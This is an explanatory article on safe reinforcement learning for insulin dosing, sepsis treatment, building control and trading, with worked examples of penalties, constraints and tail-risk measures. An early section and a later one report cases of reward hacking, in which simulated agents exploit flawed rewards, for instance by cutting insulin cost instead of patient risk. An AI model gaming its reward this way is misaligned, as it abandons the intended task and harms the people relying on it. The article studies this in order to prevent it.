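# Safe reinforcement learning in medicine, engineering and economics: methods tried and how they were tested

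## What safe reinforcement learning is and why these fields tried it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a series of decisions by using the results of earlier ones. After each decision the program receives a number, called a reward, that is higher for a better result, and it adjusts its choices to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Safe reinforcement learning covers tasks in which a bad decision does real harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to collect as much reward as possible on average in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety limits "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Later surveys still cite this definition.

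Decisions in hospitals, factories and markets often come in series, and each can affect the ones that follow. A nurse changes a drip and the patient's blood responds an hour later. A building heated too early overheats when the sun comes out. A broker who sells half of a large holding in the first hour lowers the price of the other half. Dynamic programming, the older mathematical method for such problems, computes the best decision for every possible situation. But it needs the exact probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, and the number of situations soon becomes too large for any computer to handle. Reinforcement learning works from samples of experience instead. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, says this appeals to economists because it is often easier to build a simulator than to write down a full model. Rawat also warns that where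 dynamic programming is feasible, it generally matched or beat reinforcement learning in the survey's own simulations.

### The basic terms, in one insulin drip

Seriously ill patients often receive insulin through a drip, and staff reset the rate every few hours after a blood test. Too much insulin can push blood glucose low enough to cause a seizure or death, and too little leaves it harmfully high. Doctors still aren't sure which approach suits which group of patients, which is part of the reason for trying a rule learned from data. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) turned the hospital records of 12,209 such patients into a dataset of 376,310 decisions, one for each glucose reading during treatment.

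The state is the information available when a decision is made. Here it includes recent glucose readings, the current drip rate, other drugs, laboratory results, age, sex and weight, drawn from 140 possible measurements over the previous seven days. It omits any part of the patient's condition that nobody recorded.

The action is to leave the rate alone, stop the drip, or change the rate. In the models that Frost and Harris trained, a change could be any of 14 sizes, from half a unit to five units an hour, up or down. They removed from the data any decision that changed the rate by more than 5.5 units an hour, to keep learned policies within a safer range.

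The reward is the number that grades the result. Frost and Harris compute it from the next glucose reading, $G$, in milligrams per decilitre:

$$f(G) = 1.509\,[(\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381], \qquad r = \max(0.051 - 0.1f(G)^2,\; 0.51 - f(G)^2)$$

The reward peaks at 0.51 when glucose is about 112, falls to zero near 77 and 165, and is negative outside that range. A reading of 40 gets a reward of about −0.31 and a reading of 300 about −0.29, so the formula penalises a fall of some 70 points below the ideal roughly as much as a rise of nearly 190 above it. This asymmetry reflects a medical judgement that low glucose is the more urgent danger.

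The return is the sum of rewards over the whole course of treatment, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

One of the settings Frost and Harris used was a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 per decision, which makes a reward ten decisions ahead count about 60% as much as an immediate one. They also tried discounting by the minute, because blood tests come at irregular times.

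A policy is a rule that maps the state to an action. A printed insulin chart on a ward is a policy, and so is an experienced nurse's habit. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return.

### Why the ordinary method is dangerous

The search normally runs by trial and error. A common method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action with the best estimated return and otherwise takes a random one. On the insulin drip, a random action could add five units an hour for a patient whose glucose is already falling. García and Fernández point out that most such exploration methods don't account for the risk of the actions they try. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, argue that exploring on patients would expose them to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. Exploration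 can also damage machines. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe a robot arm whose hardware can be damaged beyond repair if it exceeds its limit on torque, or twisting force, even once.

A policy can still be risky after training because reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average return. García and Fernández reproduce a small example by Matthias Heger from 1994. Ignoring a small term common to both, one policy has an average return of 311 and another has an average of 310, so the ordinary method prefers the first. But the first policy's return can be as low as 44, while the second's is never below 310. An advertiser who takes part in thousands of small auctions might reasonably accept that risk for a slightly higher average, but a fund that goes bankrupt after one bad outcome has no later rounds in which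 to earn the average.

A reward can also leave out something that matters. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a program exploits a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a test on insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, in which the real aim is a low health risk but the reward prioritises the monetary cost of insulin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar reward that also counts the cost of hospital visits, and reports that the resulting policy minimises spending but not the risk to the patient.

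The researchers chose that reward because it was wrong, and nobody would write it for a real ward. But subtly flawed rewards are easy to write by accident. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tried nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks, including glucose control, and found that more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the real goal.

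Designers can account for danger in the problem by including a penalty in the reward, limiting a separate count of harm, or using a measure of the worst outcomes. These methods cover only the harms that someone thought to include.

### Records, simulators and the live system

A program can learn from records of past decisions, from a simulator, or from the live system. Learning from records is called offline reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) notes that this puts nobody at risk during training, because the program never interacts with the real environment. But a patient's record shows only what followed the dose they received, not what other doses would have done. The corresponding test for offline learning is off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how a new policy would have performed.

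In a simulator, which is a computer model of the patient, plant or market, the program can make any number of mistakes without causing harm. Researchers test the finished policy by running it in the model and counting what goes wrong. The results depend on how well the model matches reality. Learning on the live system avoids that problem, but mistakes can cause real harm. The corresponding test is a field test, in which the policy's decisions affect real patients, equipment, customers or markets. Training and testing need not use the same source. A policy learned from records can be tested in a simulator, and one learned in a simulator can be tested in the field.

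Medical researchers rely on records because hospitals hold large numbers of them and experimenting on patients to teach a program is out of the question. Frost, Vaidya and Harris reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline learning, published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five tested their policies on historical data alone, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a trial on people. Diabetes is unusual in having a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. A bad policy can harm a patient directly, for example by giving an overdose of insulin. A policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, chooses fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and giving too little can leave the patient in untreated shock.

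Engineers usually start from a simulator, because the physics of a building or a machine is often known well enough to model. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, says that researchers generally train in a simulator such as EnergyPlus before deployment because exploring in an occupied building is costly. It cites an earlier count by Wang and Hong, in which only 11% of the building studies had reached a real building. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) also found very few studies that dealt with real deployment. In engineering, a bad policy can overheat a motor, wear out a pump, or send more current down a power line than the line can carry.

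Finance has a convenient source of data in recorded prices. Replaying years of them shows what a trading policy would have earned, a test called a backtest. This is reasonable for a trader too small to move the market, but not for large trades, because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) explains, past prices cannot show how the market would have reacted to a different large order. The program can also learn strategies that work only in the backtest, such as trading at a price that was not available in real time. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) tested several kinds of trading program in a backtest, then in paper trading (live prices, no real money), and then with real money. Strong backtest results did not reliably carry over, and none of the programs kept beating the market when trading real money. The study covers only one volatile market, but it is rare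 in testing the same methods at all three stages.

Other economic decisions are even harder to test by replaying past records. If a shop raises its prices whenever it expects a rush, its records will show high prices alongside high sales, and a naive program would treat the high prices as the cause. Rawat describes this problem as normal in economic data, since people make choices for reasons that the data do not contain. But a slightly wrong price or advertisement does little damage, so firms can experiment live in a way hospitals cannot, and Rawat's survey covers working systems in recommendations, online marketplaces and operations. Firms and investors instead fear a ruinous loss from one rare market move, or a program that spends the month's budget in a morning.

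### Three meanings of "safe"

The "and/or" in García and Fernández's definition hides a real choice. Kushwaha and colleagues, eleven years later, ask for safety limits to hold "during training and deployment", which is a much taller order. A claim that a policy is safe can mean any of the following:

- Safe while learning: the program does no unacceptable harm as it learns.
- Safe in use: the finished policy does no unacceptable harm to the real patients, equipment or money it then handles.
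- Scored as safe: the policy stayed within its limits in some test, on records or in a simulator.

None of these implies the others. A policy learned from existing records cannot harm anyone during training, but it may still recommend bad doses once it is used. Wachi and colleagues sort published algorithms by whether their safety guarantee covers the training period or only the finished policy. They list no formal safety guarantee of either kind for several of the best-known algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

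In practice, the most important mistake is to confuse a policy that scores as safe with one that is safe to use. Frost, Vaidya and Harris compared predicted and actual performance using 30 virtual diabetes patients. They trained policies on records averaged into regular blocks of time, as most hospital studies do, and used the same records to predict how the policies would perform. The predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies' actual results in the simulator. Policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from.

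Good safety scores in a simulator can also mislead, because they may not carry over to new patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients, using one patient for each age group and type of diabetes. Their targets were glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a risk index, which rises with dangerous readings, below 5. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average, with glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time. On new patients, all seven missed both targets, as time in range fell to between 74% and 78% and the risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth was far from the targets from the start, with 37% of the time in range. Training on one patient per group makes this a harsh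 test, but Kwon and colleagues chose it deliberately to imitate a shortage of data.

Zhao advises researchers to drop the single label and state which failure their study controls, over what period, and who has the authority to step in. Zhao also advises them to report the furthest stage of testing the study has reached, from old records through to monitored use on patients.

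## Stating the danger as a penalty, a limit or a tail loss

Before training starts, someone has to express the danger as a formula. Different formulas can lead to different policies, even when everybody agrees on the facts.

Suppose a program must choose between two policies. Policy A returns +10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. Policy B always returns 8. The loss of 100 is the disaster that worries the designer. Different rules lead to different choices:

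| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 8.9 | 8 | A |
| Highest average after subtracting 50 per disaster | 8.4 | 8 | A |
| Highest average after subtracting 100 per disaster | 7.9 | 8 | B |
| Disasters in at most 2% of runs, then highest average | 1%, allowed | 0%, allowed | A |
| No disasters at all | 1%, excluded | 0%, allowed | B |
| Highest average over the worst 5% of runs | −12 | 8 | B |
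| Highest average if disasters may be three times as likely | 6.7 | 8 | B |

### A penalty in the reward

The easiest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs:

$$r' = r - p\,c$$

Here $c$ is the cost (in this example, 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise) and $p$ is the size of the penalty. Training then proceeds as usual. Researchers have used hazard penalties of this kind to learn sepsis treatments from hospital records.

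A penalty fails when the reward outweighs it. With a penalty of $p$, policy A's average return becomes $8.9 - 0.01p$, so the program chooses B only if $p$ is above 90. With a penalty of 50, it still chooses A, because the penalty applies only once in a hundred runs, even though it is five times A's ordinary return of 10. The necessary size also depends on the rest of the problem. If A's ordinary return rose from 10 to 12, the penalty would have to exceed 288.

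Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a requirement that must be met. One reason is the work needed to find the right penalty size. In a case they reproduce, the designer wanted to remove half of a neural network's parameters and needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty.

Sometimes a penalty of any size gives the wrong answer. Their example is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If the designer instead minimises $\cos x + p \sin x$, a $p$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and a $p$ above 1 gives $x = 0$, which is needlessly cautious.

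The same problem arises in choosing between policies A and B. If the designer will accept disasters in 0.5% of runs, the best plan is to use A in a random half of the runs and B in the rest, for an average return of 8.45. A scores higher with any penalty below 90, and B with any penalty above it. At exactly 90 they tie, so the right mix scores no better than any other.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty hides decisions about safety, because reducing it can look like routine tuning and is harder to notice than raising a stated limit. They still consider penalties reasonable for soft preferences.

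### A limit on average cost

A constrained policy maximises the average return $J_R(\pi)$ while keeping the average total cost $J_C(\pi)$ within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Many programs solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which is a penalty that training adjusts:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The method repeats a short cycle:

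1. Set $\lambda$ to a starting value, usually zero.
2. Improve the policy using the reward $r - \lambda c$.
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
4. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a chosen step size.
5. Return to step 2.

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for exceeding the limit.

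Suppose the limit on disasters is 0.5% and the step size is 2,400. Policy A exceeds the limit by 0.005, so $\lambda$ rises by 12 each round. After eight rounds it reaches 96, which is above 90, and the program switches to B. Policy B has no disasters, so $\lambda$ falls to 84 and the program switches back to A, then keeps alternating between the two. The average disaster rate over these alternating rounds exactly meets the limit, but if training stops on A, the final policy exceeds it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best constrained policy may have to choose between actions at random, which could be hard to justify to a patient.

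Training on larger problems can oscillate too. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, and one that reacts too strongly makes it overcautious. To remedy this, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel add terms that respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. The method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating and correcting for outside disturbances, but it was tested only in simulation.

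Even a perfectly enforced limit on average cost can allow rare disasters. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times that limit.

They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On one task, constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139. Across all nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst 10% averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Eight of the nine also exceeded the limit on average, so they failed even the weaker standard.

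### A limit on the probability of harm

A designer can instead limit how often a harmful event happens:

$$P_\pi(\text{harm at any point in the run}) \le \xi$$

Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a patient's death, a bankruptcy and a blackout. A limit of 2% on the chance of disaster allows policy A, whatever the size of the loss. If the loss were 150 instead of 100, A would still meet the limit and still have the higher average, at 8.4.

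The period a limit covers also matters. A fund that faced policy A's odds every month would have a 70% chance of at least one disaster within ten years, so a limit of 2% per month gives very little protection to an investor who cannot recover from bankruptcy.

A limit on the probability of at least one unsafe step is hard to solve for directly. Wachi and colleagues explain that some methods limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, since that number is never lower than the probability. Meeting the second limit therefore guarantees the first, but it can be too strict. If 1% of runs become unsafe and each stays unsafe for ten steps, the expected number is 0.1, which fails a limit of 0.02 even though the probability is only 0.01. Another method counts 1 when a run enters a failure state and then ends the run. If the program discounts later steps, it understates late failures. At a discount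 factor of 0.99 per step, a failure at step 100 counts as only 0.37.

Small probabilities are also hard to measure. A test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing policy A's disaster. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the usual estimates become unreliable when violations are rare. It proposes Cantelli's inequality, which uses the mean and variance of the cost to bound the probability that it is high. This helps when many runs have some cost, but a sample of policy A's runs without a disaster has no variance, so the bound gives no warning.

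### A limit at every step

The strictest common rule applies to each decision separately:

$$P_\pi(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi) = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t$$

This suits a maximum dose, the voltage on a power grid or the pressure in a chemical reactor. It excludes policy A. Engineers often enforce it with a shield, which blocks an unsafe action before it takes effect.

A limit on each step doesn't necessarily limit the total. Five doses can each be acceptable and still add up to an overdose. One solution is to include the remaining allowance in the state. Tetteh and Fleming describe a version that starts at $z_0 = 1$ and subtracts each cost as a share of the total limit:

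$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t/d$$

The program can then see how much harm it has left to spend, and training penalises it for going below zero.

A policy can also obey the limit now but reach a state where it can no longer avoid breaking it later. For example, a reactor may be below its maximum pressure but already heating too fast to stop. Wachi and colleagues point out that ordinary algorithms rely on the assumption that the system can eventually get from any state to any other, which is untrue after a catastrophe. They cite a method by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires the program to keep a way back to its initial safe state.

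Some designers use a neural network to estimate a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes oscillation worse. The network can wrongly penalise safe states near a hazard, or lose the learned penalty for a dangerous state as the policy changes.

A complete ban on risk can also rule out every option, because every choice for a critically ill patient, including no treatment, carries some risk of death.

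### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst stated fraction of cases. It takes into account both how often a disaster happens and how bad it is. For policy A, the worst 5% of runs consists of the 1% that end in disaster and another 4% that return 10:

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-100) + 0.04 \times 10}{0.05} = -12$$

With a disaster of 150 the result would fall to −22. Policy B's CVaR is always 8.

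Programs often use another formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 for investment portfolios. For a return $Z$ and a worst fraction $\alpha$, it is:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_v \left\{ v - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(v - Z,\,0)] \right\}$$

The number $v$ is a trial threshold. The formula averages how far returns fall below $v$, divides by $\alpha$, and subtracts the result from $v$. For policy A, the best threshold is 10. Only the disaster falls below it, by 110, so the average shortfall is 1.1 and the formula gives $10 - 1.1/0.05 = -12$. A threshold of 0 gives a lower value, −20. This form lets a program search for the threshold and the policy together without first sorting every outcome.

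A common shortcut, averaging every outcome at or below the 5% cutoff, can choose the wrong policy. Policy A's cutoff is 10 and none of its outcomes are above 10, so the shortcut returns A's ordinary average of 8.9 and selects A. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) gives a milder case, in which the average loss in the worst 10% is 30 but the shortcut gives 20. Acerbi and Tasche warned in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2001) that definitions which agree for continuous loss distributions can differ for discontinuous ones. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) still presents the shortcut and the tail average as equal.

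CVaR is also harder to use over a series of decisions. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step fails to find the best policy. Whether a bad result belongs to the worst 5% of whole runs depends on what happened earlier in the run.

The solution is to keep the threshold as part of the state and subtract each reward from it. If the threshold starts at 10 and the first reward is 4, the remaining rewards must total at least 6 to avoid a shortfall. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this method, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) searches a grid of starting thresholds to find a nearly optimal policy. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR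 MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) learns policies for every size of worst fraction in a single training run, but it also needs a grid of thresholds, which introduces some error. Some financial programs avoid the extra state variable by measuring risk again at each date.

### Learning the spread of outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the expected return of each action, which doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, often as a list of quantiles. The 95% quantile of cost, for example, is the level that cost stays at or below 95% of the time.

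*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how a program learns these values. For each quantile, the program compares its prediction with the immediate cost plus the discounted costs predicted for the next state. It weights the error by its direction. For the 95% quantile, the weight is 0.95 if the prediction is too low and 0.05 if it is too high, so the prediction rises until only about 5% of outcomes are above it. Averaging the worst quantiles gives an estimate of CVaR.

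The result depends on the number of quantiles. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest five for policy A are −100, 10, 10, 10 and 10, which average exactly −12. Tetteh and Fleming used 16 quantiles in their method. The lowest of 16 would represent roughly the 3% point, so for policy A all 16 would be 10 and the −100 outcome would not appear.

The program also needs enough bad outcomes to learn from, but *BCPPO* (2026) notes that rare events leave little data about the cost of some actions. Tetteh and Fleming partly compensated for this by drawing a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost.

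Tetteh and Fleming's results suggest that a better measure of risk is not always enough. On navigation tasks with many hazards, they tried four kinds of stricter limit, including one that used quantiles. Returns fell almost to zero, yet the worst 10% of runs still averaged a cost of more than 130, against a limit of 25. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, their quantile method kept the worst 10% within the limit in every training run on three of four tasks. But a version that penalised average cost also succeeded on the two tasks where they tried it. They found that the worst cases were controlled where many runs were both safe and successful. They caution that this is only an association, because all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks.

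### Protection against an uncertain model

All the calculations so far assume that the probabilities are right. Robust methods consider a set $U$ of plausible models and choose the policy with the best average under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in U} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[Z]$$

*Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (Gelissen and Yuan, 2026) describes the financial version as considering adverse return distributions near a reference model.

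Policy A has the higher average only if its disaster rate is below about 1.8%. Suppose the evidence for the 1% rate is a single disaster in 100 recorded runs. A policy with a true rate of 3% would produce one disaster or none in about 19% of samples of 100 runs, so this record is too short to rule out a 3% rate with confidence. At 3%, A's average is 6.7, and a robust method that allows for that rate chooses B.

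CVaR gives some of the same protection as a robust method. Policy A's CVaR of −12 is what its ordinary average would be if disasters were 20 times as likely. But neither method helps with a danger that the model leaves out entirely. A robust method can also be too cautious if its set includes models that nobody has good reason to believe.

### When a better average harms some people

An average can improve because large gains for some patients outweigh losses for others. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by comparing each action $a$ with a reference action $a'$. Their harm rate is the probability that the chosen action gives a person with characteristics $x$ a worse outcome $Y$ than the reference would have:

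$$HR(x;a,a') = P(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x)$$

Their example has four patients and two decisions between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but an average harm rate of 1/2. Choosing surgery first and then medication lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to 1/4.

Nobody can observe what the other treatment would have done for the same patient. Suppose half of patients would score 10 on medication and half 0, while half would score 11 on surgery and half 1. Surgery harms nobody if the same patients do well on both treatments, but it harms half of them if those who do well on one do badly on the other. The records would look identical in both cases.

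Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how closely the two outcomes are related, and they recommend trying a range of values. They also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which the data alone cannot confirm. Their program estimates the harm rate, subtracts a multiple of it from each outcome, and learns from the adjusted data. This is another penalty, so choosing its size poses the same problem as before. They also describe a version with a limit.

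Li and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated records of 8,916 HIV patients, although the paper calls the dataset real-world. At one setting, the estimated harm rate fell from 0.268 to 0.081, while the estimated outcome fell by about 16%, from 6.063 to 5.112. The paper calls the outcomes comparable. Both the harm rates and the outcomes are off-policy estimates, and no patient received the recommended treatments. The reported harm rate for the ordinary policy also stays the same under every assumed relationship between outcomes, which is odd because their formula depends on that relationship.

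### Which choice suits which danger

A penalty or a limit on average harm is suitable when the harm is frequent, reversible and spread over many cases, such as a slightly overheated office or an advertising campaign that overspends on some days. The limit is better when someone has already set a figure, such as a monthly budget.

When the harm is irreversible and engineers can predict it one step ahead, a limit at every step is the natural choice. Many limits on pressure and current are of this kind. When some risk is unavoidable, as with death in intensive care, a limit on the probability of harm is more realistic, but it should cover the whole period of exposure. CVaR is useful when rare losses vary greatly in size, as they do in finance. A robust method is worth adding to any of these when the estimate of a rare danger comes from only a few events.

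Who bears the harm also matters. A patient can't offset one bad result against many good ones, as an insurer can. A limit on average harm across patients may therefore allow serious harm to a small group, so a hospital would need separate limits for such groups or a measure like the harm rate. Designers can also combine rules. For example, Kushwaha and colleagues sketch a treatment system with both a maximum dose and a limit on the probability of death.

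### A cost that measures the wrong thing

None of these rules helps if the cost measures the real harm poorly, as when the simulated insulin tests used money as a proxy for health. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the flawed reward instead measured the patient's health risk, and the real goal was to reduce the total cost of insulin and hospital visits. Larger models lowered the risk of dangerously low glucose but used more insulin.

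Leaving a cost out of the reward can do the same damage. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a simulated pandemic in which the reward includes infections and economic results but not the political cost of lockdowns. The resulting policy keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected.

Even a cost that measures the right thing can be too crude. Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 1 to every glucose reading below 70. A reading of 40, which can be an emergency, then counts the same as a reading of 69, and a policy that causes one severe low scores better than a policy that causes two mild ones. Making the cost rise as glucose falls would correct this, but the cost would still miss any low that began and ended between two blood tests.

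## Learning treatment rules from hospital records

A program that is not allowed to experiment on patients has to learn from what doctors have already done. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Later studies still reuse much of its design.

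Sepsis is a hard case because doctors disagree about how to treat it. The traditional approach is to give fluids until they bring no further improvement and then start vasopressors, aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, note that a single target no longer seems right for every patient and that the balance between the two treatments is still disputed. The AI Clinician has no target pressure and instead looks for the doses that were associated with survival.

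### How the AI Clinician learned

The training data came from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions at a US teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers built the system in five steps:

1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour blocks.
2. Describe the patient in each block by 48 features from the electronic record, then sort similar descriptions into 750 groups. Each group is a state.
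3. Sort the doses of each treatment into five bands. Five bands of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.
4. Give a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and a negative one if the patient had died.
5. Estimate the value of every action in every state, and recommend the action with the highest value.

A common method for the last step is Q-learning, which the Imperial College team used in a later version. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from giving dose $a$ in state $s$, and adjusts it after each recorded decision:

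$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the patient's next state and $\eta$ is a step size. For example, if the estimate for a dose is 40, the block brings no reward, and the best estimate in the next state is 60, then a step size of 0.1 with no discounting raises the dose's estimate to 42. The reward comes only at the end of a patient's record, so the program must go through the records many times before a death or a recovery affects its estimates for the first few hours.

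Each simplification causes a problem. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations, some of which doctors rarely or never chose. The program's recommendations depend only on the current state, so it could recommend a sudden change in a vasopressor dose where usual practice would be gradual, as Habli and colleagues point out. The reward depends only on survival, so hours of dangerously low blood pressure don't reduce it if the patient lives.

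### Staying close to recorded practice

Q-learning is particularly prone to error when it learns only from records, because its formula uses the highest estimated value in the next state, even if that value belongs to a dose no doctor gave there. If the program has overestimated that dose by chance, the formula selects the overestimate and passes it back to earlier decisions. A program learning by trial and error would eventually try the dose and correct the estimate, but the records contain no results that could correct it.

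Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the ordinary training error $L_Q$:

$$L = L_Q + \beta\left[\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})\right]$$

Training averages the penalty over all the recorded decisions. The first term in the brackets depends mostly on the highest estimates in the state, and the second subtracts the estimate for the dose that the doctor actually gave, $a_{\text{rec}}$. Suppose there are only two doses, with estimates of 0.6 and 0.9, and doctors always gave the first. The penalty is 0.85. Lowering the second estimate to 0.3 reduces the penalty to 0.55, and no recorded outcome raises the estimate again, so the program then chooses the first dose.

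The designer chooses $\beta$. A larger value pushes the estimates further below the true values and makes the policy more averse to risk (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem in a different way, by never asking for the value of a dose that is absent from the records. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, used it for sepsis. Their program first estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state from the doses that doctors gave there. An estimate that is too low counts 0.7 in training and one that is too high counts 0.3, so $V$ leans towards the better recorded doses. The policy then imitates the doctors, but gives each recorded decision a weight:

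$$w = \min\left(e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/3},\; 20\right)$$

A dose that did better than expected gets more weight. Returns in this study range from −1 for death to 1 for survival, so even the best possible dose gets less than four times the weight of the worst. This keeps the policy fairly close to what doctors did.

Caution about unfamiliar doses doesn't guarantee a good policy. In Liang and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC-III, conservative Q-learning had an estimated value of 0.411, below the 0.528 of the clinicians whose decisions it learned from, though such off-policy estimates can be unreliable. A more basic limitation is that both methods rely on recorded practice without checking whether it was safe.

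### A penalty for four hazards

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) checked the decisions of the AI Clinician and the doctors for four dangerous choices. The researchers took these hazards from expert opinion and published research, and expert clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds. Two of the choices involve doses that are too small, and two involve doses that are too large. All pressures are in mmHg.

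| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dose | Clinicians' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, fluid at most 20 ml an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Excessive vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg a minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Untreated lack of fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
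| Excessive fluid | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres retained | Fluid above 240 ml an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The thresholds are debatable. There is no agreed cutoff for low blood pressure, and Festor and colleagues say that central venous pressure is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, though it is the closest one available in the data.

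The table shows why staying close to recorded practice isn't enough. At more than half of the decision points with a pressure below 55, clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid. The records contain thousands of examples of that choice, so a conservative method's penalty for unfamiliar doses does not discourage it.

To discourage these choices, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions, then retrained the program. They found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change the policy.

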